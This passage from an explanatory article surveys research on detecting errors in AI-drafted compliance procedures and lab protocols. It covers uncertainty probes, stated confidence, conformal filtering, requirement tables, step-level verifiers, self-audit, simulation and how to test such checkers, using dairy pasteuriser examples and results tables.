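| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 72% | 71% | 95% |

The probes did almost as well on the medical prompts as on the long factual ones, although the training data included no prompts from the medical set. The other three methods all did much worse on long answers than on trivia.

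In a draft of 200 statements, 10 of them wrong, a LoRA probe with these rates would flag about 7 of the wrong statements and 19 of the right ones. That is a precision of 27%, compared with 17% for semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

The labels also contain errors. When the researchers planted false details in text based on Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

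A probe needs access to a model's activations, which companies that use a closed model don't have. But a probe on one open model can check text from another, with an AUC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on the first model's own text. A company could therefore run a closed model's draft through an open model with a probe attached. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because those models had learned facts that the smaller ones hadn't.

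For compliance work, the more serious limitation is that many errors combine real details in the wrong way, like the eggnog instruction that paired a real temperature with the wrong holding time. Obeso and colleagues did not train their probes specifically to detect such errors. But the probes did detect many wrong solutions to mathematics problems, so they may detect more than invented details.

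### The model's stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own stated confidence. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested whether this confidence falls at the step where a model makes a mistake. Four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated as percentages their confidence in that step and their confidence that every step so far was right.

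The models made 15,200 attempts. Theron focused on problems that a model solved only some of the time, which gave him 2,017 solutions with an error. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each, with the correct solution for reference and the percentages removed. In a check on 100 solutions with known errors, it found the exact step in 85.

These results are for the models' confidence that every step so far was right:

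| Model | Average confidence at the first wrong step | Drops of 10 points or more at that step | Same drops at comparable correct steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

The percentages were almost useless for finding the error. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as wrong, so late steps were wrong more often than early ones. A program that looked only at the step number would have scored an AUC of 0.69 to 0.74, so he calculated the AUC separately for each position in the solution.

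He then cut the solutions off just after the first error, replaced the model's percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. With 10%, Llama reached the right answer 20.8% of the time, up from 10.6% with 95%. But when he did the same after a correct step, the lower number reduced Llama's success from 81.8% to 68.8%.

An automatic checker could use this effect by inserting a low confidence wherever it suspected a mistake. It would do more good than harm only if its precision exceeded a break-even point:

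Break-even precision = loss on correct steps ÷ (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

For Llama, the break-even point is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. The other models' break-even points ranged from 36% to 67% under the same instructions. In the invented draft with 10 errors in 200 statements, a LoRA probe had a precision of only 27%, so adding doubt to every flagged statement could easily make such a draft worse.

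The models in this study are small, and none was trained for long reasoning. Theron also did not test whether they would have judged their steps better in a separate conversation. Stated confidence can do better on other tasks. In the 2025 survey's comparison, it was the best method for finding errors in biographies for both models tested. A company would therefore need to test stated confidence on its own kind of document before using or rejecting it.

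### Deleting doubtful claims

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the statements are right, so that 90% of the statements scored at 90% are right. Calibration alone doesn't make scores useful for finding errors. If a model gets 95% of its statements right and gives every one a score of 95%, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use them to tell which statements to check.

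Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, offer a way to turn even a poorly calibrated score into a guarantee. Their method, conformal filtering, removes the least certain claims from a text:

1. Experts check every claim in a set of past drafts.
2. A program scores each claim, for example by counting how many new samples also contain it.
3. For each draft, the program finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the wrong claims.
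4. It sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of drafts and α is the failure rate that the company will accept.
5. In each new draft, it deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

The result is that:

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

With 19 checked past drafts and a 10% failure rate, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the program uses the second-highest threshold. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 checked drafts.

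Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three collections. For biographies, the share of texts with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the filter removed around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the filter removed only about 10% of the claims.

The guarantee holds only if the new draft and the checked ones are as alike as drafts drawn at random from the same pile. A new model, a different product or a revised standard could break this condition. The guarantee also depends on the experts' judgement, so if they all accept validation at normal flow, the filter will treat it as correct.

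The 90% figure is also an average over many drafts. A dairy that filtered 80 cleaning procedures and 20 validation plans could reach 90% with 78 correct cleaning procedures and only 12 correct validation plans.

To remove confident errors, the filter must also delete correct claims. In the pasteuriser example, nine answers out of ten supported validation at normal flow. Removing that claim would require a threshold above 90%, which would also delete every correct claim on which even one answer in ten differed. If all ten answers had supported normal flow, the filter could have removed the claim only by deleting the whole document.

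If a document counts as correct whenever it contains no false claims, then an empty document is correct. This test is wrong for a procedure, which can also fail by leaving out a requirement. Suppose the model is unsure about the line "Divert milk whenever the display shows less than 72.5 °C", and a filter that removes uncertain claims deletes it. Everything left in the procedure may be true, but the procedure is now non-compliant because operators no longer have a limit.

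Deleting one step can also damage others. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which builds on Mohri and Hashimoto's work, points out that they treat a text as factual if each claim is supported on its own. A procedure could pass that test even if the filter had deleted step 6 and another step still required comparing a reading with "the limit in step 6".

Replacing each doubtful value with a marked blank would be safer, and the guarantee would still hold because a blank contains no claim. The more the filter removed, the more blanks someone would have to fill. If it removed statements at the same rate as in the biographies, a draft with 200 statements would have about 100 blanks.

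## Checking a procedure against its requirements and its process

A model's uncertainty can reveal that it guessed a clause number, but not what the clause requires or how fast the dairy's pump can run. Checking those details takes information from outside the draft, such as the current standard, a set of rules or a simulation of the equipment. These checks can catch errors that look reasonable, but a faulty draft can still pass if the information is incomplete or contains the same mistake.

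### Requirement tables

A requirement table has one row for every requirement that applies to the procedure. To build one, a company retrieves the current standard and splits it into single requirements. For each one, it records where the procedure deals with it and what evidence shows that the instruction works. Here are three rows for the dairy's faulty draft, with invented step numbers:

| Requirement | Location in the procedure | Evidence |
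|---|---|---|
| Heat every particle of milk to at least 72 °C | Step 6: send milk forward when the display shows 72.0 °C or more | Calibration record: the thermometer may read 0.5 °C high |
| Hold every particle at that temperature continuously for at least 15 seconds | Step 9: validate the holding time in three runs at 5,000 L/h | Three results of 18.0 seconds, none at the pump's top speed |
| Heat milk with at least 10% fat or added sweetener to at least 75 °C | | |

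Someone who reads the draft from start to finish sees nothing wrong where the third instruction should be, but the table shows the omission as an empty cell. The language models that Fu and colleagues tested also found deleted lines more easily when a marker showed each gap. The dairy can add a step for sweetened and fatty milk or limit the procedure to other products.

The first two rows would pass if the table recorded only locations. The evidence column shows that the milk may be at 71.5 °C when the display shows 72.0 °C, and that nobody has tested the fastest flow.

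A model can fill in the table, but it may put an irrelevant step in a cell that should be empty. If the model has to copy the exact words from the procedure, a simple program can confirm that the procedure contains them. A person still has to judge whether the quoted step meets the requirement.

*CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) tested a similar method on company policies, which are less technical than operating procedures. For each of 240 questions based on regulatory guidelines, the system searched 45 company documents for relevant passages and had a language model answer "pass" or "fail". Judged against expert analysts' verdicts, the final version had a detection rate of 85% and an F1 score of 78. If both figures are for detecting failed requirements, the precision was about 72%, and the system missed about one failure in seven.

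### Where requirement tables fail

A search can return the right passage without the words that qualify it. *GraphCompliance* (2025) points out that a provision may depend on a parent clause, a definition, an exception or a cross-reference, which may not resemble the search terms. A search for the milk rule's holding time could return the line with 161 °F and 15 seconds but not the note on fat and sweeteners. The table would then have no third row, so it would have no empty cell. A search can also return an old edition that is still online.

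Splitting the text into requirements can introduce more gaps. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which models extracted this kind of information from regulations. When given direct instructions, the models often chose the wrong level of detail, which led to missing elements or inconsistent structures. The results could also vary between runs.

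A model may pass a row that contains several conditions because the procedure meets one of them. A sample row from Roman and colleagues covers whether staff have assigned roles for responding to security incidents. Under the guidelines, the analyst must confirm that the policy names the roles and documents their responsibilities, and that someone has reviewed the policy within the past 12 months. A policy with well-defined roles but no recent review should fail, yet a model that looked only for roles would pass it.

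*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this mistake. A model judged that an organisation had complied with a data-protection rule because the organisation had published details of its outsourcing, but overlooked the rule's conditions on timing. The paper proposes turning regulations into executable code, which can test each condition separately.

Some requirements don't have a clear pass or fail. Roman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that simple rules can't evaluate a substantial share of regulatory requirements, partly because regulators leave some wording vague to allow flexibility. For example, a model could fill the row for section 211.100 of the US drug rules with the draft's own claim that it assures a drug's properties, although FDA would look for process validation.

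The most serious failure is leaving a requirement out of the table. The owner of Purolea didn't know that process validation was compulsory, so a table based on her own knowledge would have had no row for it. The milk rule also doesn't include the top speed of this dairy's pump. Rows therefore have to come from equipment manuals, calibration records and past failures as well as from the standard.

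### Checking each step

A step-level verifier judges every step in the context of the whole procedure. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained one for biology protocols. They collected published protocols, used language models to create faulty versions, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to label each step, and the protocol as a whole, as correct or wrong. In use, the verifier gets the goal and the draft but no correct version, so it relies on what it learned from the labelled examples.

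The test set had 2,649 protocols of at most seven steps, of which 1,345 were correct. Shao and colleagues also prompted general-purpose models to judge the same steps and protocols:

| Model | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Faulty protocols flagged | Correct protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70% | 1.6% | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-6-luna | 57% | 8.4% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% | 10.6% | 76% | 50% |
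| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 2.7% | 51% | 10% |

The false-alarm rates for steps are low compared with those for protocols, but false alarms add up over a long document. In a correct procedure of 40 steps, BioPRM would wrongly flag 0.6 steps on average and GPT-6-luna 3.3.

Training on individual steps barely improved the verdict on the whole protocol. Shao and colleagues trained another model to give only that verdict. It scored 91.8% on average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, while BioPRM scored 93.5%. The main benefit of step-level training is that an engineer can see which steps to check.

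BioPRM's lead over the general-purpose models may be smaller in practice. Shao and colleagues trained it on errors they had created in the same way as the test errors, while the other models had only a prompt. They did not test it on errors that people or models had made without being asked to.

The results also varied by type of error. To get credit here, BioPRM had to flag the step and name the type:

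| Type | What is wrong with the step | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation doesn't suit the procedure | 84.6 |
| Object | The material doesn't suit the operation | 71.9 |
| Parameter | A value, unit or condition is wrong | 66.1 |
| State | The step needs something that earlier steps have not set up or have used up | 60.0 |

The detection rate for state errors was only 49%. Of the four error types, these are closest to omissions, because a missing step can leave a later one without what it needs. But Shao and colleagues don't count every omitted prerequisite as an error. A protocol can leave out optional details, or preparation that belongs to another part of the experiment, and still be correct. An unspecified value isn't an error in itself either, so a cooling sheet with an instruction to measure the soup's temperature but no limit could pass. A company that used such a verifier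 for compliance would need stricter labels.

### Finding an error and repairing it

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a system could repair errors as well as recognise them. The software translates written laboratory protocols into instructions for machines and people. Before translating, it looks for defects, proposes a minimal correction, and checks that the correction solves the problem without changing anything else. It can repeat this up to 12 times. If the evidence can't settle an ambiguity, the software leaves it for a person to clarify.

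The researchers planted one error in each of 2,000 biology protocols, 500 of each of four types. In the table, the percentage is how often a system named the right type of error. The second figure is a repair score out of 100, which two language models assigned by comparing the repaired protocol with the original. LabCompiler's results are for the version with a memory of lessons from 400 other planted errors.

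| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential step deleted | 80%, 39 | 78%, 39 | 94%, 44 |
| Value or material replaced | 73%, 53 | 79%, 61 | 86%, 64 |
| Two distant steps made inconsistent | 48%, 55 | 54%, 56 | 67%, 72 |
| Instruction or value made vague | 48%, 27 | 47%, 25 | 64%, 35 |

The systems identified most deletions correctly but repaired them poorly. The rest of the protocol contains evidence of what an inconsistent step should say, but it may contain none for a deleted step or a vague quantity. In a separate test on 400 protocols, repeated checking also helped more with inconsistencies, raising the repair score by 10.4 points, compared with 1.7 points for deletions.

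The high figures for deletions are compatible with the evidence that model judges miss omissions. Every protocol in this test contained an error, so a system could never raise a false alarm. Guessing among the four error types would be right a quarter of the time. A system might also choose "deletion" whenever it detected nothing wrong in the remaining text.

### Self-auditing against supplied rules

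A company can put its rules in the prompt and have the drafting model check its own work. The danger is that the model damages correct passages while repairing others. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextGuard*, tried to prevent this by having the model sort its findings into four lists before revising:

- requirements that the draft meets
- facts that it uses correctly
- requirements that it may have missed
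- content that may be wrong.

Extra checks cover areas including format, the order of steps and exceptions to rules. The model then revises the draft with instructions to fix the items on the last two lists and preserve those on the first two. If the new version is much shorter or has lost protected content, the system keeps the original draft.

Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,899 tasks in which a model has to apply unfamiliar rules or information from its prompt. Each task has an average of 16.6 criteria, and an answer counts as solved only if it meets all of them. The following results are for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model:

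| Kind of task | Number | Solved by first draft | Solved after self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | 201 | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| Operational procedures | 185 | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Instructional procedures | 57 | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| All tasks | 1,899 | 9.6% | 13.8% |

Operational procedures improved the most of the three, but nine in ten answers on technical standards still missed at least one criterion. Instructional procedures fell from eight solved tasks to three, which could be partly chance. A 9-billion-parameter model improved from 10.4% to 15.8% overall. Jin and colleagues tested no leading models, which would probably write better first drafts.

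The protected lists did help. With them, the method solved 140 tasks that the first draft had failed and failed 60 that the draft had solved. Without them, the figures were 108 and 88.

Even so, revision could make a good draft worse. The full method repaired 34.3% of the criteria that a draft had failed and broke 9.3% of those it had met. Suppose a procedure has to meet 200 requirements and the draft breaks 10:

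Requirements repaired = 10 × 0.343 = 3.4

Requirements newly broken = 190 × 0.093 = 17.7

At these rates, revision helps only if the draft fails more than about 21% of its requirements. Some of the apparent damage may be noise, because the model that graded the answers was not fully consistent. For a nearly finished procedure, it would be safer to give the lists of possible faults to a person and leave the text alone.

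### Calculation, simulation and formal rules

A program can test values directly if it has a formula and the facts about the plant. For the pasteuriser, it needs the tube's volume, the pump's top speed and the 20% allowance for the fastest milk:

Shortest holding time = 25 ÷ 6,500 × 3,600 ÷ 1.2 = 11.5 seconds

This is below the required 15 seconds, so the program would reject the plan to validate only at normal flow. Turning the formula around gives the highest flow that would comply:

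Maximum flow = 25 × 3,600 ÷ (15 × 1.2) = 5,000 litres per hour

The dairy would therefore have to limit the pump to its normal speed, then confirm the holding time by measurement. A second rule could check that the diversion setting allows for the thermometer's possible error.

A formula may not be enough to check a procedure when the outcome depends on a sequence of events. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test programs for industrial controllers, the computers that read a plant's sensors and operate its motors, conveyors and grippers. Such a program is a procedure that a machine carries out. In each cycle, the program reads the simulated sensors and sends commands, the simulated equipment responds, and the sensor readings change.

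In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than usual, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. Validating a pasteuriser only at normal flow is a similar mistake, because it also ignores variation that the process allows.

Kim, Lee and colleagues created 100 tasks based on patterns in real industrial projects and tested each program under several conditions, for a total of 473 combinations. GPT-5.5's programs succeeded in 84% of cases on easy and medium tasks, but in only 25% on hard tasks, in which independent jobs share equipment.

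Many of the failures came from programs that had passed a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs. Of the cases in which GPT-5.5's program passed this check, 37% ended in a failed task, a safety violation or both. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 31%, but the check had already rejected more of its programs.

The simulation scores safety separately because a program can complete its task and still break a safety rule, for example by moving equipment when it should be stationary. On hard tasks that involved moving equipment into position, GPT-5.5 completed 16% of cases and violated a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran.

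In formal verification, software tries to prove that a program always obeys a written rule, called a property, rather than testing the program under selected conditions. If the property is wrong, a faulty program can pass. In one case, a program had to pass a workpiece to a receiver. It waited for confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece before letting go, but the receiver could confirm this only after the program had let go, so the program could never finish. It still passed its checks because a language model had also generated the properties, which contained the same misunderstanding. The simulation exposed the error.

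This was one of four published methods that combine code generation with checks such as compiling, testing or formal verification. Kim, Lee and colleagues adapted all four to use GPT-5.5. Among programs that passed the basic check, 41% to 49% of cases still failed or violated a safety rule, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5 alone. Adding a verification stage did not reliably improve the results, though the original methods might do better with larger computing budgets.

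A simulation can also contain wrong assumptions. This one models response times and object positions but not contact forces, so it wouldn't show a gripper crushing a part. A holding time that is too short for the fastest milk would pass a test in a simulated pasteuriser where all the milk moves at the same speed.

### What each check contributes

The four approaches find different errors and need different preparation:

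| Check | Errors it can find | Reference it needs | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement table | Omissions, weakened requirements and missing evidence | The current standard and plant records | Listing requirements, interpreting vague ones and judging the evidence |
| Step-level verifier | Unsuitable actions, materials and values, and steps that lack what they need | Many labelled procedures from the same field | Checking the labels, confirming flags and supplying missing steps |
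| Self-audit | Missed or misapplied rules | The applicable rules, in the prompt | Choosing the rules and checking every change |
| Calculation, simulation or formal rules | Values and sequences that fail under permitted conditions | Formulas or a model of the equipment, with measured values | Building the model, testing it and writing the rules independently of the draft |

For the pasteuriser, a reviewer could use the table to find the missing rule on sweetened milk, and calculation to find the wrong flow and the wrong diversion setting. The alarm at 72.0 °C is harder to catch because it doesn't break the milk rule. Someone would first have to add a requirement that the alarm give warning before the milk fails, then supply readings from a period of stable running.

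A small plant could start with a table and a few calculations in a spreadsheet. A simulation or a trained verifier costs much more to build, so it makes more sense for a company with many similar procedures or a process that is dangerous to test.

### Testing a checker

A company should test a checker on documents with known answers before relying on it. The test needs documents with planted errors, documents with real errors and correct documents.

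Planted errors show which kinds of fault the checker can find. Some of the errors should be deletions, and the checker should get credit only if it points to the right place. Each faulty document can be a copy of a correct one with a single change, like the paired mechanics problems that Yang and Wang wrote.

The correct documents show how often the checker raises false alarms. Some should be untouched originals and others valid alternatives, because a checker that merely compares a draft with one approved version will flag any difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested their simulator in both ways:

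| Programs | Expected result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference programs, in 473 cases | Success with no safety violation | All as expected |
| 72 alternative programs, in 378 runs | Success with no safety violation | All as expected |
| 542 programs with planted faults | Violation of the intended rule in at least one case | All as expected |

They also had four practitioners review the task descriptions and revised 18 of the 100 in response. The perfect results show that the scoring rules work on the faults the researchers thought of, but can't show that the simulated equipment behaves like real equipment.

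Real errors test whether the results carry over. Li and colleagues collected 259 from protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and had experts correct them. The table compares how often three systems named the type of error:

| System | Planted errors | Students' errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| LabCompiler without its memory | 66.9% | 54.4% |
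| LabCompiler with its memory | 77.6% | 76.8% |

Two of the systems did better on planted errors than on real ones, so a test with only planted errors would have overstated their performance. Even the set of real errors may be too easy, since the experts kept only protocols with a clear main error and a defensible correction. It leaves out errors that the experts overlooked or disagreed about. A company can collect its own examples from deviation reports and corrections to old procedures, but these also leave out errors that nobody has found.

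The test should not include documents that the developers used to build or adjust the checker. Li and colleagues kept all versions of each protocol together, either in the development set or in the test set. Otherwise, a system developed on a protocol with one planted error could find a different error more easily in a test version of the same protocol.

The verifier's precision, the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong, also depends on how common errors are. In the BioPRM test, about 11% of the steps were wrong and precision was 85%. In a 40-step procedure with only one wrong step, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 53%. A company should therefore recalculate precision for the error rate it expects in its own drafts.

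Finally, the test needs enough errors of each type. If it includes 15 omissions and the checker finds 11, the checker's true detection rate for omissions could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 92%. That range is too wide to tell whether it finds nearly all omissions or misses half.
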